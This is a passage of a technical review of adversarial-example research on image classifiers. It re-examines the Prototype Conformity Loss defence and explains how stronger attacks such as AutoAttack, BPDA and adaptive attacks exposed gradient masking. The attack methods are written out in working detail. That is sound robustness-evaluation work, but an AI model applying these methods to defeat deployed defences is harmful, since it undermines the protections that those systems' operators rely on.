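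The 2019 experiments also included other distance-based losses at the same positions in the network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 6.93% with center loss, 24.5% with contrastive loss, 25.51% with triplet loss and 27.2% with PCL. The 1.7-point lead over triplet loss could be chance, since there were no repeated runs to show the normal variation. The lead was much larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD was 25.9% with PCL and at most 9.1% with the others. Clean accuracy there was 71.9% with PCL and about 68% with the rest. The evidence for an advantage over older distance losses therefore comes mostly from CIFAR-100.

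### Ten short steps

All these PGD figures come from an attack that was weaker than it needed to be. The 2019 paper gives ten steps of ε/10, which move at most ε in total, so from many random starts the attack could not reach the far side of the permitted range.

A pixel with an original value of 120 and a budget of 8 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack moves it in ten steps of 0.8. If the random start puts it at 113 and the gradient is positive every time, it finishes at 121, only one above its original value, when the best position may have been 128. Any start below 120 also falls short of 128. Averaged over all starting points, the pixel ends 6 above its original value instead of 8, so the attack uses about three quarters of its budget. With the same gradients, BIM starts at 120 and reaches 128.

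This could explain why BIM slightly outperformed PGD on some of the adversarially trained networks. It was not the only factor, since PGD was the stronger attack on the CIFAR-10 network trained with PCL alone (27.2% accuracy under PGD, 32.6% under BIM). There, the benefit of starting away from the original image apparently outweighed the lost distance, perhaps because the gradient at the unaltered image was a poor guide.

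Later tests by Croce and Hein show how much these settings matter. They ran PGD for 100 steps with five restarts, on the PCL model that Mustafa and colleagues had released and on a public model from Mądry and colleagues. Both tests used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Step size | Released PCL model | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 17.04% | 44.93% |
| ε/4 | 13.79% | 44.83% |
| 2ε | 4.39% | 46.46% |

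Changing the attack's step size changed the PGD-trained model's accuracy by less than two points, but the PCL model was only about a quarter as accurate at the largest step size as at the smallest. A single PGD setting could therefore give a fair estimate for the first model and a very misleading one for the second.

In the journal version, Mustafa and colleagues report a larger PGD step size than in 2019, ε/4, yet all twenty white-box PGD accuracies in the main results table are identical to those of 2019. A different step size would almost certainly have changed some of them, since it changed the released model's accuracy by three points in Croce and Hein's test. One of the two reported step sizes is probably wrong, but it is unclear from the papers which.

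### An attack that includes the prototypes

The attacks in the main results increased only the cross-entropy loss. An attacker who knows about PCL could also use the prototypes, so Mustafa and colleagues repeated the tests with an attack on the joint loss of cross-entropy and PCL. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.2% to 27.09% for PCL alone and from 46.7% to 44.75% for PCL with PGD training.

They call the drop negligible. It is small, but it means that the attack on the joint loss was stronger. 44.75% is the lowest CIFAR-10 result they report for the best network at this budget, so it would have been the better headline figure.

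The test was a reasonable first attempt at an adaptive attack (one designed for a particular defence). Its weakness is that PCL averages over the wrong classes, while an attacker needs to reach only one of them. For a cat picture close to the boundary with "dog", the attack partly pushes the features towards "ship" and "truck" instead of towards "dog". A natural next test would have aimed at one wrong prototype at a time and kept the most successful result.

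### Transferred attacks

For black-box tests, Mustafa and colleagues made adversarial examples on VGG-19, an older network design without the shortcuts of a ResNet, trained on clean images. They then tested the PCL network on these examples. The PGD examples reduced the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network only from 91.89% to 88.8%. PCL without adversarial training had 76.4% accuracy on them, and the ordinary ResNet-110 had 29.1%.

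They conclude that black-box attacks have "negligible attack potential" against their model. A second experiment, with more source networks, supports a weaker conclusion. Each row gives the network that the examples were made on, and each column the network that had to classify them:

| Source | Ordinary VGG-19 | Adversarially trained VGG-19 | Mądry and colleagues | PCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-19 | 0.0% | 16.20% | 52.71% | 88.80% |
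| Adversarially trained VGG-19 | 12.43% | 0.0% | 49.80% | 72.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 58.91% | 67.32% | 43.70% | 71.72% |
| PCL | 50.31% | 61.02% | 66.70% | 49.10% |

When the attacks were transferred from the network of Mądry and colleagues instead of the ordinary VGG-19, the PCL network's accuracy fell by another 17 points. Attacks from a second PCL network, trained separately with the same architecture, might have transferred even better. Mustafa and colleagues observe that attacks transfer better between similar architectures, but they did not test a second PCL network as the source.

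The 52.71% accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues is also surprisingly low. In their own black-box test, the network was 64.2% accurate on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy. Adversarial examples generally transfer better between similar architectures, so those made on a VGG-19 should have been less effective than those made on the copy.

### Three checks for gradient masking

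By 2019 researchers had broken many defences whose apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Mustafa and colleagues argue that PCL does not rely on it because their results pass three checks:

- Attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one step.
- White-box attacks succeed more often than black-box attacks.
- Accuracy falls as the budget grows, and reaches zero when the budget is unlimited.

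A defence that fails one of these checks probably masks its gradients, but passing all three does not rule masking out. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and each of those 900 has a permitted change that would fool it. The gradients are useful on only 450 of them. FGSM fools the network on 200 images, ten steps of PGD on 450, and transferred examples on 50. The network passes the first two checks, and its robust accuracy measured with PGD is 45%, although the true value is zero. It can also pass the third check, because a larger budget may let the attack reach regions where the gradients become useful again.

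The second check is especially easy to pass when the black-box attack is weak. An accuracy of 88.8% under transferred examples and 46.7% under PGD shows that PGD was stronger than one transfer attack. It doesn't show how the model would perform against attacks stronger than PGD, which are the ones that would expose masking.

For the third check, Mustafa and colleagues plotted accuracy against the budget only for networks without adversarial training. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, but two CIFAR-100 results elsewhere in the paper show the opposite. Under FGSM, accuracy with PCL was 56.9% at a budget of 0.03 but 49.1% at 4/255, a budget about half as large. The lower figure comes from a comparison that followed another group's model settings, so the networks may have differed, although both had a clean accuracy of 71.9%.

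Running PGD for longer, with several restarts and a range of step sizes, would have been a more direct test. If accuracy had kept falling, the original figure could not have been close to the true accuracy under attack.

### The comparison with PGD training

The claim that PCL was state of the art depends mainly on a comparison with Mądry and colleagues. At a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, PCL with PGD training scored 58.5% under PGD and the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 48.5%. The paper gives this as a relative gain of 20.6%, which is ten percentage points. The comparison table stops at 0.02 for PGD, but results elsewhere in the paper extend it to 0.03:

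| Budget | Mądry and colleagues | PCL | PCL + PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.7% | 60.1% | 75.7% |
| 0.02 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 58.5% |
| 0.03 | 43.7% | 27.2% | 46.7% |

PCL without adversarial training was less robust than PGD training at every perturbation budget. With PGD training added, PCL led by ten percentage points at a budget of 0.02 but by only three at 0.03. The lead at 0.03 falls to about one point if the 44.75% from the attack on the joint loss replaces the 46.7%.

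Differences of this size are hard to interpret because the paper contains conflicting results for what seems to be the same network. Accuracy under PGD at 0.03 is 46.7% in the main results and 49.10% in the transfer experiment. Under C&W with c = 0.1, it is 51.8% in the main results and 60.5% in the comparison with other defences. Mustafa and colleagues do not explain either discrepancy.

The 48.5% for Mądry and colleagues also looks too low. Croce and Hein tested the public model from Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, a budget more than 50% larger, with ten times as many steps, and still measured about 45%. If accuracy fell linearly from 87.3% on clean images to 45% at 8/255, it would be about 60% at 0.02, slightly above PCL's 58.5%. The real decline may not be linear, but in the same comparison the network scored 71.6% under FGSM at 0.02, 23 points above its PGD result, whereas Mądry and colleagues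 had found a gap of only about ten points at 8/255. At least part of PCL's ten-point lead may come from an underestimate of its main competitor.

Some of the other methods compared with PCL were not robust. On CIFAR-100 at a budget of 0.01, Mustafa and colleagues report robust accuracies of 38.9% for PCL without adversarial training and 18.3% for Adaptive Diversity Promoting, which trains several networks to make different mistakes. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 models trained with Adaptive Diversity Promoting and found robust accuracies of 1.02% and 0.00%. A better baseline was a method by Song and colleagues that combines adversarial training with domain adaptation. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 was 58.1%, and Croce and Hein measured 56.51%. Mustafa and colleagues report 69.4% for PCL at that budget, but under their own PGD attack.

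The 2019 paper's comparison table for MNIST leaves out the method of Mądry and colleagues, which the paper calls the state of the art. Their network had kept 89.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, while the best PCL network kept 39.8% under a much weaker attack.

The journal version adds the missing comparison with the network of Mądry and colleagues. At a budget of 0.1, Mustafa and colleagues list 95.4% for that network and 93.9% for the best PCL network. At 0.15 the figures are 93.7% and 80.2%. But they still claim in the text that PCL outperforms all existing defences by a large margin, and they repeat a relative gain of 41.4% over the second-best method on MNIST. That gain came from comparing 62.5% for PCL without adversarial training with 44.2% for a method that penalises large input gradients. With the new column in the table, the network of Mądry and colleagues ranks above PCL, with or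 without adversarial training, and the gradient-penalty method is no longer second.

### Different numbers on the code page

On the page where they released their code, Mustafa and colleagues list another set of CIFAR-10 results, which match neither of the relevant networks in the paper:

| Source of the figures | Clean | FGSM | BIM | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, PCL | 90.45% | 67.7% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 27.2% |
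| Paper, PCL + PGD training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.0% | 49.3% | 46.7% |
| Code page | 89.55% | 55.76% | 39.75% | 36.44% | 31.10% |

The code page's 31.10% accuracy under PGD is more than 15 points below the headline figure of 46.7%. The page labels this row "Ours", the name the papers use for PCL without adversarial training. Compared with the papers' results for that network, accuracy on the page is about four points higher under PGD and twelve points lower under FGSM. The ordinary network's clean accuracy is 92.15% on the page and 90.80% in the paper, so Mustafa and colleagues may have retrained both networks before releasing the code.

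The journal version does not resolve the difference. It links to the same code, reprints the 2019 results and does not mention the 31.10%.

The gap affects how to read later tests. Croce and Hein examined the released model, which had a clean accuracy of 89.16%. They list its reported robust accuracy as 32.32%, which is close to what the code page reports but matches no PGD figure there or in the two papers. Their stronger attacks reduced it to 0.28%. The fall was therefore from about 32%, not from 46.7%, which may belong to a different network.

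### How later authors reused the figures

Later papers often copied the 2019 results instead of testing PCL again. *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, which shares two authors with the PCL paper, lists PCL at 46.7% on CIFAR-10, 36.1% on CIFAR-100 and 47.7% on SVHN. It reports 83.5%, 48.0% and 66.8% for its own method and presents the differences as gains in robustness. It also uses the same three checks to argue against gradient masking. Such a comparison can show which method is more robust only if the attacks were equally effective against both.

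*Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* also introduces errors. Its CIFAR-10 row for PCL with adversarial training combines results from two networks. The 75.8% accuracy under FGSM comes from the FGSM-trained network, and the 46.7% under PGD comes from the PGD-trained one. For MNIST, it uses only the FGSM-trained network, which scored 34.5% under PGD, although the PGD-trained one scored 39.8%. Its tables label the undefended networks ResNet-50, but their accuracies exactly match those Mustafa and colleagues reported for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a six-layer network on MNIST.

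Surveys repeated the conclusions too. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) describes PCL as ensuring that a limited perturbation can no longer deceive the network. It adds that PCL resists white-box attacks less well than black-box ones because it does not use gradient masking. Mustafa and colleagues had reasoned the other way, inferring the absence of masking from the gap between the two kinds of attack. The survey thus presents the conclusion of a weak test as an established property of the defence, three years after Croce and Hein published their results.

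## What stronger attacks found in 2020, and why

Researchers knew how robustness tests can go wrong well before PCL appeared. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors had all claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part.

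### How a defence can hide its gradients

Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it classifies the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Because the rounded image looks much like the original, the attacker can keep the rounding on the forward pass and compute the gradient on the backward pass as if the rounding did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

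Other defences transform the image at random, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws. A third group passes the image through a long loop of calculations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. Against these defences, the attacker writes the image as the output of a simpler function and searches over the inputs to that function.

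With these methods and a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two of the defences to 0%: thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of on–off values, and stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops units of the network. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it masked its gradients.

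They also list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

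Mustafa and colleagues' three checks for PCL cover every sign of gradient masking except random sampling. But Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not appear in every case of masking, and that masking can arise by accident. Even a network built entirely from differentiable layers, like PCL's, can have gradients that lead an attacker to a poor local maximum of the loss.

In February 2019, two months before the first version of the PCL paper, Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist. They stress that a useless defence could pass all of it. Even so, several items would probably have exposed the problem with PCL. They advise testers to check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't make the attack more successful, to try several step sizes, and to include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. They also say that running several near-identical attacks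 adds little, and give BIM and PGD as an example. The PCL tests used five attacks, including both of these and MIM, which is BIM with momentum. Mustafa and colleagues did follow one important recommendation by releasing a trained model, which allowed other people to test it.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein thought a checklist was not enough, because even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get a bad estimate of robustness. They wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning it to the defence. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

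The first attack is Auto-PGD, or APGD, which sets its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far, so the early steps explore the permitted range and the later ones search more finely around the most promising point. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

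On most models, APGD is only slightly stronger than PGD with the best fixed setting. Averaged over 43 models, robust accuracy under the cross-entropy loss was 54.00% with APGD and 54.84% with PGD. But APGD doesn't require anyone to guess the right setting, and a bad guess can make an unusual model look much more robust than it is.

AutoAttack runs APGD with two different losses. One is cross-entropy, which stops giving useful gradients when the logits are very large. The other is the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem:

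DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. The loss is negative while the classifier is right and becomes positive when it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. For the logits 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the two losses behave as follows in 32-bit arithmetic:

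| Quantity | Logits 3, 1, 0 | Logits 300, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 84.4% | 100% after rounding |
| Cross-entropy gradient for each logit | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.667 | −0.667 |
| DLR gradient for each logit | −0.111, 0.333, −0.222 | −0.00111, 0.00333, −0.00222 |

The DLR gradients in the last column are a hundred times smaller, but each logit changes a hundred times as much when a pixel changes. The two effects cancel, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is the same in both columns. With cross-entropy, the pixel gradient is zero in the second column, so the attack cannot start.

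AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which tries to turn the image into one particular wrong class t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because the original would equal the numerator if t were the third-ranked class, leaving the loss stuck at −1. The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Targeting one class at a time can make the attack much stronger. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence had 48.41% accuracy under untargeted DLR with five restarts and 35.93% under the targeted version.

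The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and then checks whether that change fits the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat. If g is the lead of the correct class over the target in logits, the smallest l∞ change that closes a linear gap is

g / ‖∇ₓ g‖₁

where the denominator is the sum of the sizes of the gap's gradients over all the pixel values. If the gap is 2 and that sum is 100, the answer is 0.02, or about 5/255. Since the real boundary curves, FAB moves and repeats the calculation from the new point. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the gap to 200 and the sum to 10,000, which again gives 0.02, so large logits do not hide the boundary.

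Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It changes a random square of the image by the full budget, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. The squares start large and shrink during the search. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four on colour images, but it still works when a model's gradients are useless.

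### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a model whose inventors had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and its two figures differed by 0.03 points.

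These are the CIFAR-10 results for PCL, for the public model of Mądry and colleagues and for TRADES. The budget was 8/255, except for TRADES, where it was 0.031:

| Test | PCL | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.16% | 87.14% | 84.92% |
| Reported robust accuracy | 32.32% | 47.04% | 56.43% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 8.16% | 44.75% | 55.28% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1.13% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
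| FAB | 0.71% | 44.75% | 53.45% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% | 53.10% | 59.43% |
| All four combined | 0.28% | 44.04% | 53.08% |

The two adversarially trained models each lost about three percentage points, roughly 6% of their reported robustness, while PCL lost 99%. PCL classified only 28 of the 10,000 test images correctly under all four attacks. It ranks 96th of 99 entries on the current RobustBench leaderboard, where an ordinary network scores 0.0%. This result applies only to the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The smallest successful attack on PCL might still be somewhat larger than on an ordinary network, but a test at a single budget cannot show that.

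The four attacks gave similar results on the model of Mądry and colleagues. The three that use gradients came within half a point of one another, and combining all four barely lowered the model's accuracy. The PCL model still classified 71 images correctly under FAB but only 28 under the combination, so the other attacks succeeded on at least 43 images where FAB failed.

Adversarial training didn't guarantee an accurate estimate of robustness, however. Croce and Hein reduced the robust accuracy of one variant, which trains on scattered features, from 60.6% to 36.64%, and that of another, bilateral adversarial training, from 66.9% to 26.93%. These models kept far more robustness than PCL, but their inventors had overestimated it by 24 and 40 percentage points. Although both had seemed much more robust than models trained with plain PGD, they were less robust than the model of Mądry and colleagues.

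That group's MNIST model also shows a small sign of gradient masking. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD left it at 90.57%. The likely reason is the network's thresholding filters, which leave dark pixels without a gradient. The gap is only two points, and the combined result of 88.50% is close to the reported 89.62%.

### Why the estimate for PCL was so wrong

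Two explanations are plausible. PCL encourages features to grow, so its logits might have become large enough for the cross-entropy gradient to vanish. Or the original attack may have used too few steps that were too small. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD with three losses and three step sizes, using 100 steps and five restarts each time, which helps to distinguish between these explanations. One of the losses, named CW after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit.

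The table compares PCL with another defence that shapes the features, from Pang and colleagues' *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They fix well-separated class centres in advance and train each image's features to lie close to the centre of its class. Their model in the table had no adversarial training.

| Model | Loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
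| PCL | Cross-entropy | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| PCL | CW | 18.27% | 14.75% | 4.42% |
| PCL | DLR | 22.16% | 17.10% | 4.90% |
| Pang and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% |
| Pang and colleagues | CW | 1.88% | 0.54% | 1.42% |
| Pang and colleagues | DLR | 1.94% | 0.47% | 1.75% |

Against the model of Pang and colleagues, attacks using cross-entropy failed at every step size, while attacks using either of the other losses broke the model almost completely. Against PCL, all three losses gave similar results at a given step size, and DLR, which is unaffected by large logits, was slightly less effective than cross-entropy. Vanishing gradients therefore cannot be the main reason for the PCL error, and the step size was much more important.

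These figures roughly account for the 32 points of lost accuracy. PGD with 100 steps of ε/10 and five restarts left accuracy at 17.04%, about 15 points below the reported 32.32%. Lengthening the steps to 2ε removed another 13 points. The targeted attacks, FAB and the combination of all four attacks removed the last four points. The 15-point drop is the least certain, because the attack settings behind the 32.32% are unknown. The other drops come from comparing attacks on the same released model.

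Restarts also lowered accuracy, from 8.16% after a single run of APGD with cross-entropy to 4.48% after five restarts. None of this required knowledge of PCL or its prototypes. Mustafa and colleagues would have found that most of the robustness was missing if they had run their existing attack for longer and with larger steps.

It is odd that such large steps worked best, because smaller steps work better on most models. A step of 2ε moves each pixel value to one end of its permitted range, wherever it started, so the attack jumps between corners of the permitted region and never converges. Croce and Hein suggest that where large steps work better, the defence has probably made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient search, and the steps act as an "informed random search".

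Suppose a single pixel may change by up to 8, and the loss has a small peak at +1, a dip at +3 and a much higher peak at +8. An attack that starts at 0 with steps of 0.8 climbs the small peak. The gradient on either side of that peak points back towards it, so the attack keeps moving back and forth around +1. An attack with steps of 16 reaches +8 in its first step. A real attack changes 3,072 values together, but it can get stuck in the same way. This is partial gradient masking. PCL's gradients led to an adversarial example for most images, but often only from a good starting point or with an unusually large step.

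Another hint comes from Square Attack, which reduced PCL's accuracy to 33.91% without using gradients, almost as low as the 32.32% reported for a white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing such attacks image by image, since a gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where a gradient attack fails. Average accuracy can't show this, because two attacks with nearly equal averages may break quite different images. The transferred examples in the 2019 tests were much weaker than Square Attack, so they gave no such hint.

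### Which PCL model failed

Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-110 that Mustafa and colleagues had released, so errors in retraining cannot explain the result. Mustafa and colleagues do not state on their code page which training script produced the model, so how they trained it is less clear.

The model was probably trained with PCL alone, without adversarial training, since its clean and reported robust accuracies are close to those on the code page for "Ours", the papers' name for that version. This is not certain, because Croce and Hein (2020) warn on their own code page, *AutoAttack*, that a reported accuracy may come from a different model trained with the same defence, or from only part of the test set.

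If the released model had no adversarial training, the AutoAttack result refutes the claim that PCL is robust by itself. But the main figure reported in 2019, 46.7% accuracy for PCL with PGD training, has not been tested with AutoAttack. That combination may well have kept a good part of its robustness, as other adversarially trained models did. There is no reliable figure for it, because the 46.7% was measured with a weak ten-step attack.

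Mustafa and colleagues have not responded to the result on their code page or in the journal version of their paper. The code page still lists 31.10% accuracy under PGD and does not mention AutoAttack. The journal version does not cite AutoAttack either, and it repeats the claim that PCL does not mask its gradients. Croce and Hein do not include Mustafa and colleagues among the groups they thank for supplying models or answering questions, but the PCL model was already public, so they could test it without help.

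### Other defences that shape the features

Pang and colleagues released models both with and without adversarial training, which makes their defence a useful comparison for PCL. Mao and colleagues' *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is another, since it adds a triplet loss to adversarial training. Croce and Hein obtained these results at 8/255:

| Defence | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
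|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, alone | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Mao and colleagues | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% |

The method of Pang and colleagues gave no protection by itself. With adversarial training it was about as robust as the model of Mądry and colleagues, although it used a much smaller network and had a lower clean accuracy. This suggests that adversarial training supplied the robustness, but Croce and Hein did not test the same small network with adversarial training alone. Some masking also remained. The adversarially trained version had an accuracy of 57.07% under APGD with cross-entropy but 43.50% with targeted DLR, so using only cross-entropy would have overestimated its robustness by more than 13 points.

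Mao and colleagues' model lost less than three points and stayed 3.4 points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' model, which has the same architecture. The triplet loss may explain this result, but so may other differences in training. Early stopping alone, for example, had closed most of the gaps between earlier defences.

Two later entries on RobustBench fit the pattern. ClusTR, which trains the features to form clusters, has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) reaches 53.74%. It fixes the lengths of the features and class weights, so training cannot reduce the loss by increasing them, as it can with PCL. But Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained network, with the same architecture and early stopping, scores 53.42%, so constraining the features brought at most a very small gain.

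Without adversarial training, none of these defences kept any measurable robustness at the usual budget. Croce and Hein list a reported figure for two of them, PCL and the method of Pang and colleagues, and in both cases the inventors' own tests had not revealed this. These results do not prove that separating features is useless.

### Attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack is a minimum test, as Croce and Hein say. It applies the same four attacks to every model, whereas a determined attacker would study the defence first. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues made this point in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they broke thirteen recent defences. The inventors of those defences had also tried adaptive attacks, but had not pursued them far enough. Tramèr and colleagues recommend working out why a defence might stop an existing attack, then designing the simplest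 attack that avoids that obstacle.

One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the scores jump and the gradient is a poor guide for an attack. Its inventors reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. FAB did not fool it on any image, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. The four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced it to 18.50%, which correctly showed that the defence was weak but still overestimated its robustness. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, after 30 restarts of Square Attack, and reports that an adaptive attack reduced another model with the same defence to 0.16%.

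PCL acts on the hidden layers, so they are the obvious target for an adaptive attack. *LAFEAT* describes an attack of this kind. Conventional attacks use only the network's final output, but an intermediate layer may be easier to mislead, and its error can carry through to that output. In the paper's experiments, attacking the hidden features lowered the accuracy of several models that had seemed robust to PGD. Mustafa and colleagues' attack on PCL's joint loss had also targeted the hidden layers, but it took only ten steps, so it may have stopped too early to exploit what they knew about the defence.

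Overestimates by AutoAttack itself are more serious near the top of the leaderboard, where a few points decide which method looks best. RobustBench lists a corrected figure when someone finds a stronger attack. In three cases, researchers had added a component to a network that was already robust, and AutoAttack seemed to show an improvement:

| Added component | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
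|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations from the network's features, and the stronger attack on it was APGD with BPDA, the method from 2018. A Neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. The stronger attack on a network with this block was even simpler. It transferred adversarial examples made on the original network. Under the stronger attacks, both apparent gains in robustness became losses. The added components had made the networks harder to attack with AutoAttack but not more robust.

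In 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic warnings to their code for models on which the standard test may be unsuitable or insufficient. Croce and colleagues also exclude models from the leaderboard if they behave randomly, have zero gradients for most inputs, or run an optimisation loop on each image, because a fixed set of attacks is least reliable on such models.

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence from 2024, had several of the same problems as earlier defences. It shows the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the predictions from many of its layers. The paper introducing it reported high robustness under AutoAttack. It also reported that attacks on the model produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which seemed to show that the model's gradients were meaningful. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) found severe gradient masking in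 the defence, caused by the randomness and by the way the model combines its predictions. Standard adaptive methods, including averaging the gradient over many random draws, removed most of the reported robustness.

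## Contrastive losses combined with adversarial training, 2020 to 2026

PCL and similar losses gave no lasting protection by themselves, but shaping the features might still help a network that also trains on strong attacks. Most researchers who tried this from 2020 onwards used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of inputs treated as similar and pushes the rest apart. Unlike PCL, it compares images with one another and needs no prototypes. Under AutoAttack, the credible gains in accuracy over plain adversarial training are mostly between one and four percentage points.

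### The standard contrastive loss

During contrastive training, a small extra network called a projection head usually shortens an image's features to a list z of about 128 numbers. The loss compares two such lists by their cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For an image i and its partner j, Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, give the standard loss, known as InfoNCE, as

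L = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / ( exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) + Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t) ) ]

The partner j, called the positive, is usually another version of the same picture, and the sum runs over the negatives k, the other pictures in the batch. The temperature t controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is cross-entropy with similarities in place of logits, so the network learns to pick out the partner from the rest of the batch.

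Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a cat, its partner (another crop of the same photograph), a dog and a truck. The cat's similarity is 0.9 to its partner, 0.1 to the dog and −0.2 to the truck. With t = 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67, so the partner's share of the total is 76% and the loss is 0.27. If an attack on the photograph lowers its similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises its similarity to the dog to 0.8, the partner's share drops to 24% and the loss rises to 1.41. With t = 0.1, the same attack would raise the loss from almost zero to 5.0.

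The formula avoids two weaknesses of PCL. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the features, so the network cannot lower the loss by enlarging them. The loss also pushes the features hardest away from the most similar negative, whereas PCL gives every wrong class equal weight. In the attacked example, the push away from the dog is about seven times as strong as the push away from the truck.

A contrastive loss does not limit how far an attack can move an image's features. In *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), Bui, Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss and ordinary image alterations such as cropping. It reached 93.80% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Training has to include attacked images to make the model robust.

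### RoCL: attacks without labels

Kim, Tack and Hwang combined contrastive training with attacks that need no class labels, in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). They call their method Robust Contrastive Learning, or RoCL. It extends SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns from unlabelled pictures, and works as follows:

1. Make two random versions of each picture by cropping, flipping and recolouring it.
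2. Attack one version with PGD so as to raise the contrastive loss. The attack makes the picture look to the network like some other picture in the batch, so it needs no label.
3. Update the network so that both versions and the attacked version have similar features.
4. After training, replace the projection head with a linear layer and use labelled images to teach that layer the classes.

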